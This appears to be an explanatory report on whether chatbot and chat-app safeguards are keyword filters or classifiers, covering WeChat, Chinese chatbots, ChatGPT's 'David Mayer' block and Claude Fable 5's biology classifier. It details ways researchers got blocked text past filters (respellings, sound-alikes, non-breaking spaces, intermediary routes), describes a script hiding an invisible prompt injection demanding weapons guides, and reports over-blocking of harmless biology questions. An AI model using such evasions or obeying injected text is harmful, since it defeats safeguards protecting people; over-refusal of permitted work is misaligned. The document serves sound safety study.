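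### Word combinations on WeChat

The older apps include WeChat, China's most popular chat app. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested it in *One App, Two Systems* (2016). WeChat's filter runs on the company's servers, so the researchers couldn't read its keyword list. They collected 26,821 words and phrases from the lists of other Chinese apps and sent them to a group chat from an account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number. Blocked messages never arrived, and nobody in the chat saw a notice.

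To save time, the researchers pasted in a few hundred entries at once. If WeChat blocked the message, they sent each half separately and kept halving whichever half was blocked. This finds one blocked entry among 256 in eight rounds. But sometimes WeChat blocked the whole message and let both halves through, because the block was triggered by several words together and the split had separated them.

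Citizen Lab found 174 triggers, made up of 95 phrases and 79 combinations of terms. One combination was "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement". The army killed protesters around Beijing's Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, and the subject is still taboo in China. Each of the three terms got through alone, but WeChat blocked a message in which the sender mentioned having a birthday on June 4, being a student and reading a book about democracy movements.

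That message mentions all three terms harmlessly. WeChat also blocked the phrase "June 4 Memorial" but delivered "Today is June fourth, I will go to the memorial", which is much closer to the taboo subject than the birthday message. A list of phrases and combinations easily explains both decisions, which a classifier that judged meaning would be unlikely to make.

WeChat's list of blocked terms kept changing. In August 2016, it blocked a combination of terms about a strike in the city of Lianyungang, but had stopped by November. Citizen Lab's *WeChat Censorship* reports more than 500 blocked combinations about COVID-19 in 2020. For that study, the researchers sent words from news stories from one Canadian account to another Canadian account and a Chinese account, and looked for messages that reached only the Canadian recipient, according to South China Morning Post's *WeChat reportedly censors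 messages about coronavirus even when they’re true*. A Citizen Lab researcher says in South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China* that some blocks lasted only a few days.

### 240 questions for five chatbots

Ablove and colleagues worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions on sensitive subjects. They prepared each in English, in the simplified characters used in mainland China and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, making 240 versions. The five services they tested were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

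From 9 to 16 March 2025, the researchers sent every version to every service five times, a total of 6,000 messages. A program typed each question into the service's website one character at a time, at a human pace, and started a new conversation for each. They ran these tests from the United States. In February they had also tested from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where the input filters behaved just as consistently.

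### How network traffic separates a block from a refusal

DeepSeek's website shows much the same apology whether a filter or the model itself declined the question. The researchers therefore intercepted and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service. A chatbot sends its answer in small pieces as it generates them, so the traffic contains text that the page later removes. The traffic also contains codes that the page never displays.

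The researchers counted an input block if an error code arrived before any search or answer. DeepSeek and Kimi sent codes containing "content-filter". Qwen's code was "data-inspection-failed", followed by "input" or "output" to show the stage.

Output blocks came after part of the answer had arrived. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, its server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page then showed only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. Kimi made 121 of its 384 blocks earlier, after it had searched the web but before it began to answer.

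Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no explicit error codes, so the results for them involve more interpretation. The researchers looked for a pop-up that suggested changing the subject and checked whether any search or answer had begun. In some cases they counted as input blocks, Doubao sent "Completed thinking" before its apology, which could mean that the model had already started work.

Unlike a filter block, a trained refusal appears in the traffic as an ordinary, complete answer with no error code. The researchers counted only 57 trained refusals, 36 of them from DeepSeek, compared with 230 blocks by DeepSeek's filters alone. Questions that produced a trained refusal did so in three of five tries on average.

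*R1dacted* (2025) tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B directly, not through the company's chat service, and found that the model clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. This fits Ablove and colleagues' finding that most of Qwen's visible censorship came from outside the model, although they tested a different model on Qwen's website and used different prompts.

Training can also change an answer without causing a refusal, and a test that records only blocks and passes would count that answer as a pass. The researchers asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. It called this a normal rotation of officials once and mentioned reports of an affair the other four times. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often used sensitive terms in its written reasoning and then left them out of its answer.

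### What the services blocked

The table below shows how many questions each service blocked at least once in five tries, at any stage.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) |
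| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) |

These totals combine very different filters. Baidu-Chat blocked by far the most questions, but it made only one input block. It mostly cut off answers it had already begun to send. It also made 38 blocks, on 10 questions, just after announcing what it would search for. Baidu-Chat uses the question itself as its search terms, so these blocks work much like input blocks, and the researchers analysed the two types together.

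### Input blocks repeated, output blocks mostly didn't

If DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a question at the input stage once, it did so in all five tries. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 questions this way, in 165 out of 165 tries. If its filter had blocked these questions with a probability of 98% on each try, the chance of 165 blocks in a row would have been only 0.98¹⁶⁵ ≈ 4%. The filter must therefore have treated the same question the same way every time, or very nearly every time.

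The paper also reports 143 input blocks for DeepSeek on 70 questions, about two per question, which would contradict this. That figure is almost certainly the number of output blocks, because the paper says these made up 62.2% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, which is 143.

Of the 349 questions that triggered an output block, only 29 did so every time. (A question blocked by several services is counted once for each, and the paper's breakdown by service adds up to 32, not 29.) Output blocks vary with how the chatbot words its answer. DeepSeek blocked answers most consistently for questions such as "Who is the leader of China?", where almost any correct answer contains Xi's name.

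Repeatability is good evidence that a trained refusal didn't cause the input blocks, since trained refusals in the same study appeared inconsistently. It is much weaker evidence for a keyword filter, because a trained classifier with a fixed threshold also gives the same result for the same text until someone updates it.

### The search for the words that cause a block

Ablove and colleagues broke each blocked question into its key terms to find out what the input filters reacted to. The program spaCy picked out the names of people, places and other entities. It found none in 27% of the questions, so the experts chose terms for those. The researchers then sent every possible combination of the terms to the service, each by itself.

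A set of *n* terms has 2*ⁿ* − 1 combinations. The juice company's question "Which grape makes the sweetest juice?" might give the terms "grape", "sweetest" and "juice", which make seven messages. If the filter blocks all four messages that contain "grape" and passes the other three, "grape" alone is enough to trigger a block. If it blocks only the two that contain both "grape" and "juice", the rule requires both words.

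Every question that a service had blocked at the input stage, or that Baidu-Chat had blocked before searching, contained at least one combination that triggered the filter by itself. On Kimi, for instance, the phrase "Great Firewall", the usual name for China's internet censorship system, was enough to trigger it.

The researchers then altered the triggering terms, changing characters in English and using sound-alikes in Chinese. If the filter still blocked a term, they tried another version. Once a version got through, they tested it in the full question. All 41 questions that the input filters had blocked eventually got through. The researchers also got relevant answers past the output filters for all 197 questions those filters had blocked.

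### Were these keyword filters?

Ablove and colleagues compared normal and altered spellings, as prompts A and B of the four-prompt test do. Their bare combinations resemble prompt C, the harmless mention, because they contain no request. But a classifier trained on political text could also react to a lone name such as "Tiananmen", because most messages containing it are about the massacre. A sentence that used the terms innocently, like Citizen Lab's birthday message, would have been a better check. Ablove and colleagues also didn't report sending paraphrases without the triggering terms, as in prompt D.

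The result for all 41 questions is weaker evidence of keyword matching than it seems, because the researchers kept trying until something worked. David and colleagues' probe, which is a classifier, missed about 15% of malicious messages with typos. If a classifier had the same 15% chance of missing each altered version of a question, independently of the others, at least one of 20 versions would get through about 96% of the time (1 − 0.85²⁰). With 30 versions per question, all 41 questions would get through about 73% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a classifier might catch every version of some questions. But the 41-question paper doesn't report how many versions the researchers needed, and if the first one usually worked, the case for keyword matching would be much stronger.

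Large models have trouble with some altered Chinese text too. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests them on characters split into their parts, such as 哪 ("where") written as 口那. In one case, a model put the parts back together and correctly labelled the sentence abusive. In another, it left a hostile comment about feminists almost unchanged and judged it harmless. So if a blocked sentence gets through after its characters are split, a model may have failed to recognize it.

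The differences between languages are better evidence. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each input-blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional characters, but a largely different set in English. One would expect this if employees had written separate lists for English and Chinese and a program had converted between the two Chinese scripts. A classifier might also do worse in one language, but one trained mainly on Chinese text would probably miss questions in English that it caught in Chinese. Qwen did the opposite with two questions about disputed sovereignty, which it blocked in English but usually answered in full in Chinese.

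There is weaker evidence of keyword filtering in Kimi, which blocked the input "Who is the leader of China?" in simplified characters but not in traditional ones. The scripts write "leader of China" differently (中国领导人 and 中國領導人), so a keyword list with only the simplified phrase would explain the result. A model that interpreted the question's meaning would probably treat both versions the same way.

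*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. English, French and Japanese gave almost the same results as Mandarin, which seems to contradict the finding about languages. But the test counted both refusals and answers that followed the official line. If a filter blocks a question in Chinese and the model gives Beijing's version in English, the user learns equally little in both languages, although the cause is different.

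Keyword filters of some kind most likely explain the input blocks. The bare combinations and the language differences fit this explanation well, and three of the five companies, Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, had already filtered other services by keyword for years. The output filters are harder to judge from outside because each attempt produced a different text for them to check.

### "May 35th"

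May has 31 days, so "May 35th" means 4 June. Chinese internet users adopted it as a substitute for the date, but filters now catch it too. DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen all blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" at input, in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

A tester who sees a filter block both "June 4" and the altered version "May 35th" cannot conclude that the filter interpreted the reference, because somebody could have added "May 35th" to the list. DeepSeek's input filter also reacted to "The Song of Grass Mud Horse". The animal's Chinese name sounds like an obscenity, and internet users made it a mascot for mocking censorship. In 2016, WeChat's keyword combinations already included "Steamed Bun Xi" and "Xi-tler", two nicknames for Xi Jinping.

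A well-known substitute spelling makes a poor test. A new one that the chatbot can still read is more informative, because nobody has had a chance to add it to a blocklist. If a service blocks the well-known substitute but allows several new ones, it is probably using a list that somebody updates.

A keyword filter can catch some sound-alikes that nobody has listed. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a program that starts with a list of abusive Chinese words and a network that links characters with the same or similar sounds. The program moves along a comment and compares each stretch of text with every listed word of the same length. If each character is linked to the one in the same position in the listed word, the program flags the stretch as a possible disguise. It then has to remove false matches, since many Chinese words sound alike. In March 2025, the chatbots' input filters either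 lacked sound matching or applied it too narrowly to catch the sound-alikes that Ablove and colleagues eventually found.

### Tests since March 2025

These services change quickly. For example, Baidu-Chat began to offer DeepSeek's models alongside its own during the study period, according to Ablove and colleagues' conference slides. The service may therefore use a different combination of model and filter a few months after a test, so the earlier result may no longer apply.

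Researchers in three 2026 studies encountered restrictions on newer Chinese models while using developer interfaces rather than the chat websites. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gave 20 models extracts from companies' annual reports and asked about revenue, cash flow and legal form. No model from outside China refused any of the questions. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi, and returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Zhipu's GLM 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused questions about the American fashion company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong.

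All of these were harmless mentions, so Spörer had unintentionally run something like prompt C. The blocks suggest either keyword filters or overcautious classifiers. Kimi also refused six questions about Nintendo, although Nintendo's report contained nothing politically sensitive. Spörer considers these refusals false positives. A filter may have matched a listed string inside an innocent word, as happens with "Scunthorpe", or a classifier may have made an error.

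Kimi refused 20 questions when Spörer used Moonshot's own interface. When he sent the same requests through an intermediary company, which passed them on to Moonshot, Kimi answered all 20. The refusals therefore evidently came from a filter on the direct route rather than from the model itself. Using an intermediary doesn't remove every restriction, though. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) used an intermediary called OpenRouter to ask models to write social media posts. All but one of the Chinese models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often when the claim in the post was factually grounded but critical of China than when it was a comparable harmless one. A filter, the models' training or both could cause such a drop.

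The most recent of the three comes from *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026), in which models received up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked yes-or-no questions to identify a secretly chosen one. Moonshot, whose model was now Kimi K3, rejected the whole collection. Potash repeatedly halved the collection to find the cause, much as Citizen Lab had done with WeChat, and traced the rejection to three paragraphs. One described the navy of Taiwan, and the other two were about an intellectual who fell victim to a purge in China and an activist in detention in Hong Kong. The company Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, rejected only the paragraph about the activist.

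None of the three studies altered the spelling of whatever had caused a block, so they can't show whether the newer filters would still miss the changes that worked in 2025.

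## Is a safeguard that reacts to single words a keyword filter?

A safeguard that reacts to single words is not always a keyword filter, because a classifier trained to block a very broad subject can also react to one ordinary word. In late 2024, ChatGPT's answers broke off when they reached the name "David Mayer", almost certainly because the name was on a list. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 similarly didn't answer "What is protein?", but Anthropic says that trained classifiers decide which questions reach that model.

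### ChatGPT and "David Mayer"

Reddit users first reported on 26 November 2024 that ChatGPT could not say the name "David Mayer", according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes ChatGPT starting to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then deleting the answer and displaying "I'm unable to produce a response". The chat then ended, and users had to open a new one. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including the name anywhere in a prompt had the same effect. People soon found five more names that stopped ChatGPT: Brian Hood, David Faber, Guido Scorza, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

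The vanishing answers suggest an output filter. Although 404 Media's report seems to suggest an input filter, an output filter would also have stopped most of the chats it describes, because ChatGPT often repeats a name from the question in its answer.

An experiment with an image supports this. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put the name in faint lettering on an image of an equation, and Ars Technica reports that ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A filter that searched the user's typed text would not have found the name. The model most likely read it in the image and began to write it out.

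### Altered versions of the name

Felton (2024), in *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"*, reports that ChatGPT would say "David Meyer". A filter that allowed for one changed letter would have blocked that name too. But a good classifier might also have let it through, because changing a letter in a name can make it refer to someone else. Respelling "grape" as "gr4pe" does not change the meaning in this way.

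Sportskeeda's *We have found the puppetmaster* describes a better test. X user Mike Kirby told ChatGPT to replace each "a" with "@" and explain why it couldn't say the name. NDTV quotes the reply, in which ChatGPT wrote "d@vid m@yer" and gave its explanation without an error. The model evidently identified the name, and the filter didn't block the altered spelling. An output filter that looks for the exact name would behave this way unless it first converted "@" back to "a". This is only one user's screenshot, but it fits the other results.

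The most informative alteration changed only the space between the first and last names. In *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, Cuthbertson (2024) describes a Reddit user who asked for "David: Mayer" and then told ChatGPT to replace the colon with a non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space but has a different character code (160 instead of 32). ChatGPT wrote the name that way, but any further attempt to write it ended in the usual error, perhaps because ChatGPT had gone back to ordinary spaces. A classifier that judged which person the text was about would have little reason to treat the two spaces differently.

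Riddles and ciphers failed, but the filter didn't need to understand them. A riddle disguises the name only in the question, and once ChatGPT had solved it, it wrote the name in normal spelling, where the output filter could find it. In *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a discussion Meigo started on OpenAI's forum, another user reported that ChatGPT had no trouble understanding the name in base64, a code that turns text into a string of unrelated-looking characters. To test an output filter, a tester therefore has to get the chatbot to write the altered spelling in its answer.

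A simple list of blocked words doesn't explain one report. According to NDTV, a user asked about Mayer's connection with ChatGPT without naming him and received a notice that the prompt might violate the usage policy. The notice is worded differently from the usual error message, so a separate safeguard probably produced it.

The filter was part of the ChatGPT app, not the model itself. Ars Technica found that none of the names caused trouble in OpenAI's interface for developers, and Meigo got no errors from four OpenAI models in other companies' apps. One user reported that ChatGPT's voice mode would talk about David Mayer when the text version wouldn't. The filter's location rules out a trained refusal but not a classifier, since OpenAI could have attached either a list or a classifier to the app.

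### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. The company later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) adds that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection.

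The second statement confirms that the block was on the output, but "flagged" is ambiguous. The tool may have searched each answer for names on a list, or it may have been a model that decided which names to add to the list. The Wall Street Journal compared ChatGPT's behaviour to an old-fashioned rule that deletes the answer and shows an error if the name appears. This is the newspaper's interpretation, and OpenAI didn't describe the filter in such detail.

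Ars Technica was more definite and called it a hard-coded filter. The site first saw ChatGPT stop at a name in mid-2023, while reporting on Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue, and the dispute ended in April 2023 after OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica thinks the name filter may date from then.

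Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica was guessing when it claimed to know why OpenAI had blocked these names. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that OpenAI read his work and hadn't disputed it. A company's silence is weak evidence, especially when lawyers may be involved. Although the two sides disagreed about why each person was blocked, they agreed on the mechanism, since Techdirt also described the names as hard-coded.

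The reasons for blocking particular names remain unclear. Zittrain, a law professor, said he had never asked OpenAI to block his name. The name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, didn't trigger the filter, so the list evidently left out some people who had complained.

OpenAI's repair also looked like an edit to a list. By 3 December, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" but still stopped at the other five names, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Deleting one entry from a list would have this effect. Retraining a classifier could too, but that would be a slow way to unblock one name and might have changed the classifier's decisions about others.

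ChatGPT's own explanations were probably all guesses. It told Kirby that the name "closely matches a sensitive or flagged entity". It told another user that it had no restrictions on particular names except under privacy or copyright criteria. After the repair, it told The Independent that the cause might have been "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets", and it told The New York Times that it wasn't sure what had happened.

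### "What is protein?"

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model the day after Fable 5's release in June 2026. When the article was written soon afterwards, Fable 5 answered the same question normally.

Because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, "What is protein?" was a question about a restricted subject, like prompt A in the four-prompt test. A keyword filter with "protein" on its list and a classifier trained to block biology would both have blocked it, so a block can't show which type of safeguard was used.

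Versions of the other three prompts would have been more useful: "What is pr0tein?", "How many letters are in the word protein?" and "What do eggs and beans contain that helps build muscle?" A simple keyword filter would block only the letter-counting question, while a good biology classifier would block only the first and third.

Anthropic's own account is the best available evidence about the mechanism. Anthropic describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect both requests for restricted biology tasks and harmful answers. Its staff write a set of rules, called a constitution, to separate restricted material from allowed material. They then use these rules to produce examples for training the classifiers.

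The classifier also has a safety margin, so it blocks some material that Anthropic considers very likely harmless. Dangerous biology can look much like ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the germ that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic made the margin very wide at launch because it thought the alternative was to delay Fable 5's release by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. From outside, a classifier with such a wide margin is hard to distinguish from a filter that blocks a list of biology words.

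Anthropic built the system and had little reason to claim it used a classifier if it didn't, so its account is probably accurate. The account doesn't rule out that the system also uses a word list.

### 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an undated test that appears not to have been peer-reviewed. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They sent Fable 5 each question in a separate session and told it to reply only with the letter of the answer. Fable 5's safeguard blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them under the same conditions, which makes a fault in the test software unlikely.

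| Subject | Why the testers included it | Blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | Nothing to do with a restricted subject | 0 |
| Philosophy | Nothing to do with a restricted subject | 0 |
| Econometrics | Nothing to do with a restricted subject | 0 |
| High-school biology | Harmless, but close to a restricted subject | 15 |
| College chemistry | Harmless, but close to a restricted subject | 9 |
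| College medicine | Harmless, but close to a restricted subject | 8 |
| Virology | Restricted subject | 11 |
| Computer security | Restricted subject | 0 |

The safeguard blocked harmless questions, which is clear evidence of overblocking. One asked about natural selection among giraffes, and another asked how long muscles take to restore a chemical after intense exercise.

The totals don't show how the safeguard works, because all the questions had normal spelling and the testers didn't try harmless mentions or paraphrases. A list containing "cell", "enzyme" and a few hundred other biology words could also block most of the biology questions and none of the mathematics questions.

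The wording of some blocked questions is more helpful. One college chemistry question asked how many phases (such as solid, liquid and gas) can be in equilibrium in a mixture of three components. None of its words seems likely to be on a list of dangerous terms. "Equilibrium" and "population", a word from the giraffe question, are both common in econometrics, where Fable 5 blocked nothing. These blocks resemble a block on prompt D, the paraphrase. The answer choices, which were part of each prompt, could still have contained a listed word, but the examples fit a broad classifier better than a list.

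Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions. The testers emphasized this difference, but it could easily be chance. If the classifier were equally likely to block questions in both subjects, all four that got through would be in the same subject about 10% of the time. A classifier that blocks almost all biology should block nearly every high-school question anyway, so the surprising result is that four virology questions got through.

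The true number of blocks could be higher than 43. The testers counted a block when the programming tool Claude Code returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy. If Claude Code instead switched to Opus 4.8 with no notice in the answer, the testers would have recorded the block as an answer.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer in Fable 5's place and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference implies that Fable 5's safeguards blocked at least 37% of the questions. The share could be higher because the difference doesn't include blocked questions that Opus 4.8 got wrong.

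Vals AI's result for cybersecurity differs from that of the 120-question test, which found no blocks in computer security, probably because the two used different kinds of questions. MMLU questions test knowledge, whereas a cybersecurity benchmark may require the model to attack a practice system. The testers suggested that the classifier might respond to code and practical tasks rather than concepts. If so, a list of security terms would do the same job badly, because an exam question about an attack and a request to carry it out can share most of their words.

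### The August retraining

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version went live in Anthropic's own products on 6 August 2026. People can now expect answers to everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology.

Anthropic reports an 85% drop in biology fallbacks (switches to another model). This figure counts all fallbacks, including those where the classifier was right to block the question, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If 100 test questions triggered a fallback before the change and 15 did afterwards, some of those 15 may still be mistakes. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes a user who joked that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made.

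Anthropic's repair is consistent with a classifier, because the retraining changed decisions across a whole subject at once. OpenAI, by contrast, could unblock "David Mayer" without unblocking anyone else. "What is protein?" is a partial exception, since it got through within days of the first block, long before Anthropic's retraining. Anthropic may have made a smaller adjustment in June, or the first block may have depended on something besides the question.

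By late October, the same kind of safeguard covered Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the safeguard still blocks much of virology, toxicology and drug design, along with offensive hacking, attempts to copy the model and some work on building new AI models. Blocked biology questions go to Opus 5, and blocked hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead.

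Anthropic now counts biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, though it gives no figures. If the claim is right, Fable 5's least precise filter became one of its most precise in about three months. But Anthropic compares biology only with its other categories, so biology's rate could still be fairly high.

The checks also cover files, so a biology paper attached to the conversation could trigger a block when a person types only "Good morning". The safeguard would seem to have reacted to the greeting, but changing the spelling of "morning" would make no difference.

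### A script full of alarming names

In 2024, Ars Technica pointed out that a website could stop ChatGPT from reading a page by adding "David Mayer" to the text. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) describes a script that appears to use alarming words for the same purpose.

The researcher, who writes under that name, had visited 10,000 popular websites with an automated browser to collect fingerprinting scripts. Such a script has the browser draw a picture and then reads back the pixels. Small differences between computers affect the picture, which helps a website recognise a visitor. Developers often make the code hard to read by replacing meaningful names with random letters. In this script, some functions had names about poisoning instead, including one named as if it calculated how much ricin would make a water supply deadly.

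veritas suspected that the names were there to keep language models from explaining the code. To test this, veritas gave the script to OpenAI's Astra and explained that the names appeared to be deliberately misleading. Astra refused, citing safety risks around biological research. It refused again with a setting called Daybreak Blue switched on. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, accepted the same prompt.

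The word "ricin" may not have caused the refusal. An exact-match filter would miss it in the function's name, because programmers write such names as one word. A substring filter would find it, and so might a classifier.

The script also contained other material that could have caused a block. One string consisted of characters that most programs don't display. Each character's number was 917,504 higher than that of the ordinary character it stood for, so an invisible "g" was 917,607 instead of 103. The decoded string was a fake instruction to ignore all safety rules and write guides to several dangerous subjects, including biological weapons. Other parts contained similar but visible text about self-harm. The script also included code that, under certain conditions, would apparently read files that often hold passwords and download a program.

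The function names alone would be harmless mentions, since nobody was asking how to poison anything. But the fake instructions did ask for prohibited content, even if the author only wanted to provoke a refusal, so a classifier that read the whole script could have blocked it and been working as intended. Astra's mention of biology makes the password-reading code a less likely cause, but is consistent with either the ricin function or the hidden text.

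A tester could narrow down the cause of the refusal by removing one element at a time, much as Citizen Lab did when it split WeChat messages. Renaming the functions after fruit would show whether their names mattered. If Astra still refused, the tester could restore the names and delete the invisible string instead. These tests require no new dangerous text because they only remove or rename what is already there.

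The failed explanation also doesn't show whether the safeguard is a keyword filter. A keyword filter would ignore the explanation, but a classifier might give it little weight too, because somebody with a dangerous program could make the same claim about its function names.

It is also surprising that GLM-5.3 helped, because the script mentioned Taiwanese independence and the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and Chinese services have blocked much milder text. Veritas took these mentions to be an attempt to stop Chinese models. But the result may depend on how the request reached the model, as with Kimi, whose refusals disappeared when requests went through an intermediary. If veritas used GLM-5.3 through another company's service, any filter run by GLM-5.3's developer may not have checked the script.

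With Astra, it is difficult even to tell from outside whether a refusal comes from a separate classifier or from the model's training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a later version, which OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, could test the model with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off. Under those conditions, an early variant of that version rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, although the original GPT-6 Astra had refused them without classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. With all the safeguards switched on, both variants refused every request, so an ordinary user could not have noticed the fault or the repair.
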